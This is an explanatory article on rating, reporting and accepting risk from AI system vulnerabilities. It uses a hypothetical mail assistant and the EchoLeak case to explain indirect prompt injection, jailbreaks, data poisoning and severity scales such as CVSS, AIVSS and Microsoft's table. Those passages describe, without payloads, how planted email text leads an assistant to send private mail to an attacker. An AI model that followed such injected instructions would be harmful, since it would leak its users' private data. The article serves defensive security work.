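# Vulnerabilities in AI systems: rating them, reporting them to regulators, and accepting the risk that remains

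## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and what can be done about one?

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to read private information, make unauthorized changes, or stop a system from working. AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, plus some that come from how a model handles text, images and training data. When someone reports a vulnerability, the system's owner has to work out how severe it is, whether the law requires telling anyone, and whether to fix it or accept the risk.

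Such a report is only a finding until someone has judged it. Some findings turn out to be vulnerabilities, and others are complaints about quality or misunderstandings of what the product does. An incident is an event in which somebody attacks the system, or the system fails or causes harm. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years without an incident.

Sources define these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses "flaw" for anything that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier (a CVE), is stricter. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or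 availability. Behaviour that has no security impact should not count, but the definition sets no minimum severity.

### The mail assistant

The staff of a hypothetical company use an AI mail assistant that reads and summarises new mail as it arrives, searches the employee's mailbox and sends replies. The company built the assistant on a language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and rents the model from an outside developer. In AI law, the developer is called the provider and the company is called the deployer.

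An outside researcher reports that an email from a stranger can make the assistant send contents of the mailbox to an address the stranger chooses. The employee does not have to open the email or click anything.

Although the company is fictional, the weakness is real. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a model inside an email client that forwards chosen messages to an attacker's inbox, and a worse variant in which a malicious email makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

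### Software flaws, attacks on the model, and failures with no attacker

Findings about AI systems fall into roughly three kinds, and the owner can do very different things about each.

Ordinary software flaws sit in the code around the model, such as libraries, databases, web interfaces and access checks. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, points out that systems built on language models inherit all the usual threats to software. In one of its examples, a problem in an open-source component used by ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. A bug in the mail assistant's login page that let one employee open another's mailbox would be a flaw of this kind. It would not involve the model, and a programmer could find the faulty lines and correct them.

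Attacks on the model work through what it reads or what it learned from. Four of them come up constantly:

- Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as an instruction. The mail assistant's weakness is a prompt injection. NIST's full name for it is indirect prompt injection, because NIST also speaks of a direct form, in which users themselves type instructions that compete with the application designer's.
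- A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. In NIST's best-known case, a vision system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- Data poisoning means corrupting the material from which a model learns. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in Microsoft's early guidance on sorting such reports, imagine a company that trains its models on figures from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website, and the company trains on false data without noticing.

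Prompt injection and jailbreaking are often confused because their techniques overlap, but they differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, and any harm usually falls on other people or on the developer's reputation. In the mail assistant's case, the attacker is a third party who never logs in, and the user is the victim.

The assistant can also produce harmful output without an attacker. It might invent a delivery date, or write ruder replies to people with foreign names. NIST leaves such failures, including inaccuracy, outside its taxonomy, and the CVE Program's rules count them as vulnerabilities only if they have a security impact. These failures differ from attacks in their cause, but they can do as much damage. An assistant that sends a salary list to the wrong Smith by mistake leaks as much as one that a stranger tricked into sending it.

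The boundaries are less clear than this suggests. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the standard list of software weakness types, says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. There is also disagreement about whether the fault lies in the model or the application. NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical behaviours, including its susceptibility to adversarial input, are not vulnerabilities in the CVE sense because the model is working as designed. It says any CVE belongs to the application that failed to control access to the model. The CVE Program's AI working group leans toward the same view in a draft playbook. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves.

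Others judge only by the outcome, so they count a command that leaks sensitive data as a vulnerability, whatever mechanism it used. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, describes this position.

The two positions agree about the mail assistant. Private mail got out because the company let a program that reads strangers' messages also send mail. The positions disagree about a jailbreak that produces an offensive poem and touches nobody's data. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems classifies prompt injection by its effect. Prompt injection that exposes another user's data is a security vulnerability, while prompt injection that only influences the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately.

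### Why attacks on the model resist repair

The difficulty is easier to see by comparison with SQL injection, an older flaw named after a database language. Many websites put what a visitor types into a command for a database. In SQL injection, the visitor types something that the database then executes. Programmers can properly fix this with a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command.

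Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing inside the model marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or put markers around untrusted text, and both help. But these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

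So defenders work with rates, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of test prompts) on which an attack works. Cutting this rate from 10% to 1% helps, but an attacker who keeps trying is still likely to get through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10%, a stranger who sends twenty emails has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. At 1%, the chance falls to 18%, but two hundred emails, which are easy to send, bring it back to 87%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't account for.

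The rate is also hard to measure. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four published jailbreak methods against five openly available models. They counted a jailbreak as consistent only if an automated judge, a second model that labels answers harmful or safe, returned "harmful" on all *k* checks. Raising *k* from one to ten cut the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it mostly reflected inconsistency in the judge rather than in the jailbreaks. Changing the randomness setting of the attacked model moved success rates by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. The mail assistant's owner can measure the rate more easily than someone testing jailbreaks, because the mail log shows whether the message went out and no judge has to interpret the result.

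A jailbreak's success rate can also depend on context. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied only the context around a fixed model and jailbreak, and found that one success rate from a plain test setting can give an incomplete picture. A test on an empty trial mailbox may therefore be a poor guide to results on a mailbox with ten years of correspondence in it.

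A system's vulnerabilities can also change when its model is updated. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried matched attacks on three releases. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain was lost in the next point release. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) put the same 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to their successors. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and somewhat less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen ones. Only the direction of these changes is safe to use, because the paper reports a small fall in the success rate of text-only attacks on the GPT models, while the rates it lists for those attacks rise from 4% to 26%. Part of the increase may also come from the newer GPT and Claude models refusing fewer requests outright.

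Either way, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security-relevant event, especially where the application has access to tools or private data. The mail assistant has access to both. If the provider replaces the model, the company's test results may be out of date even though the company has changed nothing.

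### From report to closure

Under a typical disclosure policy, a company that receives a researcher's report acknowledges it, says when it will respond, and agrees on an embargo, a period in which the researcher keeps the vulnerability private while the company works on a fix. The CVE Program lists these as common elements of such policies but doesn't require any particular one.

The next step is triage, which means checking the finding, rating it and deciding how soon to deal with it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to check a finding, they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it and the reporter's location. Most of the twelve reporting systems the researchers compared collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. The mail assistant's team also needs to know which tools were switched on, and it should repeat the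 test many times and record how often the attack works, because one failed attempt proves very little.

The team should search its logs at the same stage. If an attacker has already exploited the weakness, the company has an incident as well as a vulnerability, and legal deadlines may already be running.

A vulnerability's severity rating describes how bad the technical consequences would be, often as a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its priority rating describes how soon to act, given the severity, how exposed the system is and how likely an attack is. It may be reasonable to fix a moderate flaw in a product with a million users before a severe one in an assistant that three people are trying out.

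The company should also tell the model's provider, since other customers may have the same problem. It cannot assume that the researcher's report will reach the provider, because Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default.

Then the company chooses a response, carries it out and tests again. An ordinary software flaw is closed when the corrected version ships. Some prompt injection findings are closed the same way on paper. For example, a record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, as affecting releases from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Where the defence only makes attacks succeed less often, a finding is "closed" in a weaker sense once the measures are in place, someone has accepted the remaining risk, and the file states what would reopen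 it, including a model update. The owner should still want to hear about a new phrasing that slips past a filter, even though it may not get its own CVE. Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique is not normally a new vulnerability.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

Risk managers usually distinguish four responses, and an organisation can combine them.

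- Avoid: stop the activity that creates the risk. The company could keep outside mail away from the assistant, or abandon the product. David C's advice is that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
- Reduce: make an attack less likely or less damaging. The company could mark outside text as untrusted, limit how much of the mailbox the assistant can search, and watch for unusual sending.
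- Transfer: have someone else carry part of the cost, through insurance or a contract with the provider. The mailbox is exactly as exposed as before, and legal duties generally stay where the law put them.
- Accept: leave the risk in place by a recorded decision of someone with the authority to make it.

Reducing the risk from a vulnerability can mean remediation or mitigation, which people often confuse. Remediation removes the vulnerability entirely, while mitigation lowers the chance or effect of an attack but leaves the vulnerability in place. The organisation accepts the risk that remains after either, which is called the residual risk.

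Whether the company mitigates or remediates the mail assistant's vulnerability depends on where it puts the safeguard. Training, markers and filters all act on how the model reads the text, so they mitigate. David C prefers safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send mail from an employee's account. If the company's code blocks all sending while the assistant handles a stranger's message, and no other route leads out, then the company has remediated the reported leak. The model is as easy to confuse as before, but it can do little as a result. The assistant also can no longer answer outside mail on its own, which may have been why the company bought it.

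Suppose the company compromises by letting the assistant draft replies to strangers but requiring an employee to approve each one. Somebody will eventually approve a bad draft without reading it, and a director signs a record accepting that risk. The signature settles whether the company will live with the risk, but not whether it must notify anyone. Notification laws have their own triggers, such as whether an attacker has exploited the flaw or whether personal data got out. A leak of a few subject lines might earn a low severity score and still be reportable if a stranger obtained them from a real mailbox, while a far worse flaw that the company's own testers caught before launch might not be. The signature also doesn't stop a deadline that began when the company learned of an attack, cancel a contractual promise to tell customers about known weaknesses, or prevent the researcher from publishing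 when the embargo ends.

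## How is the severity of a finding rated?

The usual scale for severity is CVSS, which the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. A rater picks one of a few set values for each of several metrics, and CVSS converts these choices into a score. FIRST published version 4.0 in November 2023, but many vulnerability records still carry scores from version 3.1, which is also easier to calculate by hand.

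### The version 3.1 formula

The base score uses eight metrics, which are meant to have the same values wherever the product runs.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
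| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm spreads to something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much harm of each kind results | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

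The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three harms: ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A).
2. Compute the impact. If scope is unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS. If scope is changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵.
3. Compute how easy the attack is: Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
4. Add impact and exploitability, multiply by 1.08 if scope is changed, cap the result at 10 and round it up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

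Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical. Raters write their choices as a string of abbreviations called a vector so others can check the score. Optional temporal and environmental metrics adjust the score for things like the maturity of exploit code and the system's importance to its owner, but most published scores are base scores only.

### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5?

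EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data to the attacker. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5 (High).

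Both scores come out of the formula if the raters agreed on how the attack works and differed on its effects. An attack over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The rest of the sum looks like this:

| | 7.5 (NVD) | 9.3 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N |
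| ISS | 0.56 | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 | 7.52 × 0.628 − 0.004 = 4.72 |
| Impact + exploitability | 7.48 | 8.60 |
| After the scope multiplier | 7.48 | 9.29 |

On these vectors, the gap of 1.8 comes from two choices. Changing only the scope would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only the integrity impact from none to low would raise it to 8.2. The scores alone don't prove that the raters made these choices, because different vectors can share a score. For example, a scope-changing attack that needs a click but lets the attacker read and alter all data also scores 9.3.

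Rating scope as changed or unchanged is defensible here. If Copilot and the mailbox are one product, the damage stays inside it and scope is unchanged. If the mailbox has its own access rules and Copilot merely has permission to read it, the damage has crossed a boundary and scope is changed. The integrity rating is also debatable, since the attacker certainly altered what Copilot did but may not have altered any stored data. These questions come up constantly with assistants, which are built to connect systems that used to be separate.

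### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST removed scope from version 4.0. Raters now assess confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and once for any subsequent systems the attack reaches through it (SC, SI, SA). This shows where the harm falls, but raters still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends, so two of them could disagree about EchoLeak.

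User interaction is now rated "none", "passive" or "active". "Passive" covers ordinary behaviour that happens to trigger the attack, and "active" covers a deliberate step such as dismissing a warning. An employee who asks Copilot a routine question arguably fits "passive". The mail assistant reads new mail as it arrives, so its rating is "none".

Version 4.0 also splits attack complexity into two metrics. The one that keeps the name measures the effort of getting around defences, while the new one, attack requirements (AT), records whether success depends on conditions in the target's deployment. Exploit maturity is the only old temporal metric that still affects the score. Supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, add information without changing the score.

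FIRST sorted the possible vectors into 270 groups, had experts rank them, and publishes a table of scores with rules for interpolating within each group. In practice, people use a calculator because there is no longer a short formula for the score.

If the stranger's email works on most attempts in the company's tests, the vector for the mail assistant's flaw is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, and its base score is 8.7, or High. Here the mailbox is part of the vulnerable system, and the outgoing message is the route of the leak, with no separate harm to integrity.

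### What CVSS can't express about AI

CVSS does not record how often an attack succeeds. In version 3.1, attack complexity is either low or high. Setting it to high in the 7.5 vector for EchoLeak lowers the score to 5.9, whether the attack works one time in three or one time in three thousand. In version 4.0, a rater can use the attack requirements metric to record that an attacker may have to try several times, but this too is a yes-or-no choice. A lower score can also mislead when attempts take little effort, because the attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

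CVSS has no metric for the autonomy or tools of an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email, to achieve a goal. The impact metrics can reflect the effects of both if the rater knows which tools are connected. But the same model might draft text in one company and make payments in another, so a single base score for the model would suit at most one of them. Each company can use the environmental metrics to adjust the score for its own deployment, but it has to do this itself.

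The score does not count harm caused by what a model writes. If a user gets a model to write instructions for a weapon without exposing or altering data or interrupting a service, the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all "none" and the score is 0. The mail assistant's rude replies to people with foreign names would also score 0.

### The OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System

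OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for AI systems' autonomy and use of tools. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and there appears to be no later version. AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more severe. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool but would be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

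The calculation starts from a CVSS 4.0 score. OWASP tells raters not to use version 3.1 scores, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores would do. It then fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the "Agentic AI Risk Score", is the amount that the agent's abilities add to the severity score. The rater scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1, and the factor sum is their total. The last column applies the factors to the mail assistant.

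| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain language directly drives actions | 1 |
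| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switching | Takes on roles dynamically | 0 |
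| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known partners | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change tools or control flow, or run code it generates | 0 |

The scores add up to 5, though some are debatable. Another rater might give persistence a 1, for example, because a malicious email stays in the mailbox, where a later search could find it, even though the assistant keeps no memory of its own between sessions.

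The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default as high as 0.97 because a prompt injection is often plain text that needs no further preparation, and because attackers' own agents can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones tested under realistic conditions. The default is 1.00 because OWASP considers safeguards for agents often incomplete or easy to bypass.

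The researcher has demonstrated the attack and the company has no safeguards yet, so AARS = (10 − 8.7) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63. This gives an AIVSS of 9.33, which rounds to 9.3 and moves the finding from High to Critical.

Now suppose an employee must approve every reply to a stranger. Autonomy falls only to 0.5, because the assistant still answers colleagues on its own. The company also claims partial mitigation. If the CVSS score stays at 8.7, the result is (8.7 + 0.57) × 0.83 = 7.7. The approval step counts twice, once by reducing autonomy and once as mitigation. The result is also below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor.

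The arithmetic has some other odd effects:

- The factors matter most for flaws that CVSS rates as mild. With a CVSS score of 9.4, they can add at most 0.6. In one of OWASP's own examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1.
- OWASP's ten worked examples all come out High or Critical, whereas their CVSS scores cover all four bands. The examples assume no effective safeguards, so they are bad cases by design, but a scale that puts everything near the top is not much help in choosing what to fix first.
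- Small judgements can change the band. In the 2.1 example, OWASP scores self-modification as 1 because the assistant updates its own goals. Its definitions fit 0.5 at least as well, and 0.5 would bring the result down to 6.7, or Medium.
- Tools can count twice. OWASP tells raters to include every system that the agent can reach when they score CVSS's subsequent-system impact, and then scores tools again as a factor.
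- A measured success rate has no place in the formula. OWASP argues that assessment should shift from exploitability towards probability, but its non-determinism factor only ever raises the score. An injection that works 1% of the time can get the same score as one that works 90% of the time.

OWASP warns that the scores only rank findings, so users shouldn't average them or treat the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful. It also considers the 0.67 limit on mitigation provisional until organisations report real data. Its most practical advice is for findings with a low CVSS score and a high AIVSS score, where it recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw.

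#### The decision tree

According to version 0.8, which doesn't include a decision tree, OWASP is working on one with partners to complement the score. A draft is available in *AIVSS*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses CERT/CC's method for deciding how soon to act, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The draft is unfinished and has a placeholder for an introduction, but its table is complete.

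The rater makes three decisions. The first is whether the vulnerability has no known exploit, has been publicly demonstrated (or has a well-known method of exploitation), or is being actively exploited. The second is the type of agent. A "copilot" works under human oversight and can't run code, a "specialist" has significant autonomy in one domain, and a "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems. The third is whether the effects of a compromise would be contained, significant for a major business function, or critical for the organisation's survival or public safety.

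| Exploitation | Agent | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Public | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
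| Active | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

"Scheduled" means during regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means sooner. These outcomes are priorities, so they don't measure the same thing as the score.

The mail assistant is a specialist system, and injection by email is a well-known method even if the researcher has published nothing. If the flaw exposes one employee's mailbox, the harm is contained and the fix can wait for regular maintenance. If it exposes every mailbox in the company, the harm is at least significant and the company should act out of cycle. If the logs also show that an attacker has used the flaw, the company should act immediately. Under the AIVSS formula, the same evidence would raise the score only from 9.3 to 9.4.

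### Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems

Microsoft rates severity using a lookup table with four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Its security response team treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

The first category in Microsoft's table is inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes a model's response without changing the model. It covers prompt injection and input perturbation, which is Microsoft's term for adversarial examples. An attack that can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click at least once.

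The other category is inferential information disclosure, in which an attacker works out secret information from the model's answers. The rating depends on how sensitive the information is, and the attack only counts if the attacker can be confident enough in what they inferred.

| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's design or weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Critical | Important | Low |
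| Unknown details of a training record, or the whole record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data, or general properties of that data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Other users' inputs | Important | Low | Low |

These categories add to Microsoft's existing ones. For instance, Microsoft rates the theft of a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure.

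Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the 2023 announcement of the first version, explains the reasoning behind the ratings more clearly. The ability to insert text into a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour. An adversarial example had to work consistently and have a demonstrable security impact. A rating went up if other people saw the manipulated response or if it was used in decisions about them. If only the attacker saw the response, the finding was out of scope.

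The 2023 version also had a category for poisoned models and training data, which the June 2026 version of the page does not list. It treated extraction of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) as a type of vulnerability, but Microsoft now says it isn't one.

The mail assistant's flaw is Critical on this scale because a stranger can steal an employee's mail without the employee doing anything. If the company makes employees approve replies to strangers, the flaw becomes Important. Raters can reach these answers quickly, but the table is coarse. Stealing one subject line gets the same rating as stealing ten years of correspondence, and success rates affect the rating only through the general allowance for ease of exploitation.

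Microsoft does not assign a severity level to content problems, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the model's response is and whether the information is already available elsewhere.

### Does AI security need its own scale?

Barlow (2026) argues in *Beyond CVSS* that it mostly doesn't. Barlow writes for Intigriti, a company that runs programmes in which businesses pay outside researchers to report flaws. In one of Barlow's examples, a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order. This breaches confidentiality, and CVSS can rate it like any other leak.

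Barlow would use a separate scale only for safety findings, meaning harmful or unacceptable behaviour that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The harm from these findings depends on the business. For example, hateful text in marketing for a children's book is much worse for the company than the same text on an internal page. Each customer should therefore define its own worst cases, and the rating should reflect the outcome and how repeatable it is, regardless of how clever the jailbreak was. Intigriti sells this kind of custom rating table, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

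One objection to using CVSS for AI is that its scores vary too little to distinguish attacks. Bahar and Wazan found this when raters applied version 3.1 to individual attacks on language models. The finding is unsurprising, since many prompt injections arrive over the network and need no privileges, so they get the same values on those metrics. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, accept the finding but attribute it to how people use CVSS. They apply version 3.1's exploitability metrics to whole attack paths, with a hypothetical hospital assistant as their example. To leak health records, an attacker might have to intercept a connection or misuse an account before injecting a prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step, combine the scores along the path, and then change the metrics to estimate how much each safeguard would help. Where no comparable CVE exists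 for a step, they assume its values, so the result depends on those assumptions.

Another objection is that repeatability matters for security findings too. Barlow wants to count it when rating harmful content, but the company also needs to know whether the stranger's email works once in two attempts or once in two thousand.

For the mail assistant, the choice of scale makes little difference. The flaw is High on CVSS 4.0 and Critical on both AIVSS and Microsoft's table. A company could reasonably use CVSS for a leak like this and record the measured success rate, the connected tools and the number of exposed mailboxes beside the score. There is a stronger case for AIVSS when an agent has a mild flaw but dangerous powers, though OWASP has not yet calibrated the scale's numbers against real incidents.

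The case for a separate scale is much stronger for content findings, because CVSS scores them 0 or gives nothing useful. Developers have begun to build such a scale for jailbreaks. In mid-2026, when Anthropic restored its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension over export controls, it published an early draft of a severity framework. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Such measures suit a jailbreak that helps someone write malware, but they would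 be little use for the mail assistant's rude replies, which give nobody a new capability. The company would still need its own table of the kind Barlow describes.

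## How far can severity ratings be trusted?

Two people who rate the same flaw with CVSS often choose different values, and the same person often chooses differently when rating it again. Most of the evidence concerns version 3.1 and ordinary software flaws, and very little concerns attacks against AI models.

### Human raters

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. In winter 2020/21, each participant rated four real flaws from a set of eight. The study measured agreement on scope, user interaction and attack vector because experts had said these metrics often cause arguments.

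Participants agreed little on scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers checked this, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means full agreement.

Agreement on user interaction depended on the flaw. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. When the victim had to click a specially made link, 76% of participants answered that the attack required user interaction, but only 58% did when the code was already on the page, and agreement fell to 0.02. The official answer is "required" in both cases, because the victim has to visit the page. The same question comes up with AI assistants whenever an employee's routine request sets off an attack. For a flaw like EchoLeak, answering "required" instead of "none" would lower a score of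 7.5 to 6.5, changing the rating from High to Medium.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of their flaws again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, 27 to a higher one and 24 to a lower one. Two of the four flaws in this follow-up were minor weaknesses that some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score at all, but ratings of the other two changed about as often, in 25 of 59 cases.

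These figures probably overstate the disagreement on a typical flaw, since the researchers looked for contentious cases. But disagreement was also common in a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues describe. In it, 384 people used version 2 to rate flaws, most of them chosen at random, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity level from the NVD's.

Experience doesn't seem to help much. In the 2020/21 survey, years of working with CVSS made no measurable difference. Participants who used the CVSS documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it.

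Organisations disagree with each other too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores for 44,180 CVEs rated by both the NVD and the issuing organisation. For 73% of the issuing organisations, the median CVE differed from the NVD's rating on at least one of the eight metrics. This falls to 48% if a missing NVD score counts as agreement. The differences were mainly in attack complexity, user interaction and impact.

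Zhang and colleagues discussed these cases with the NVD, several issuing organisations and the group that maintains CVSS. They concluded that some differences come from human error but others are justified. They found that the situation has improved since 2025.

### Different scoring systems

Scoring systems also rank the same flaws differently, partly because they measure different things. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days, but not how much damage they would do.

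*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (the decision-tree method behind CERT/CC's draft for AI) and the Exploitability Index, an academic machine-learning model. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that only five flaws made the top 100 on all four. Four random lists of 100 would share about 0.5 flaws on average, so the systems agree more than chance would predict, but far too little to be interchangeable.

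Koscinski and colleagues also checked EPSS against the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered the catalogue had scored above 50% on EPSS beforehand. This is a harsh test of accuracy. If EPSS gives a hundred flaws a 10% chance each and attackers exploit ten, the forecasts were accurate even though none exceeded 50%. But a company that acts only on scores above 50% will miss most of the flaws that end up in the catalogue.

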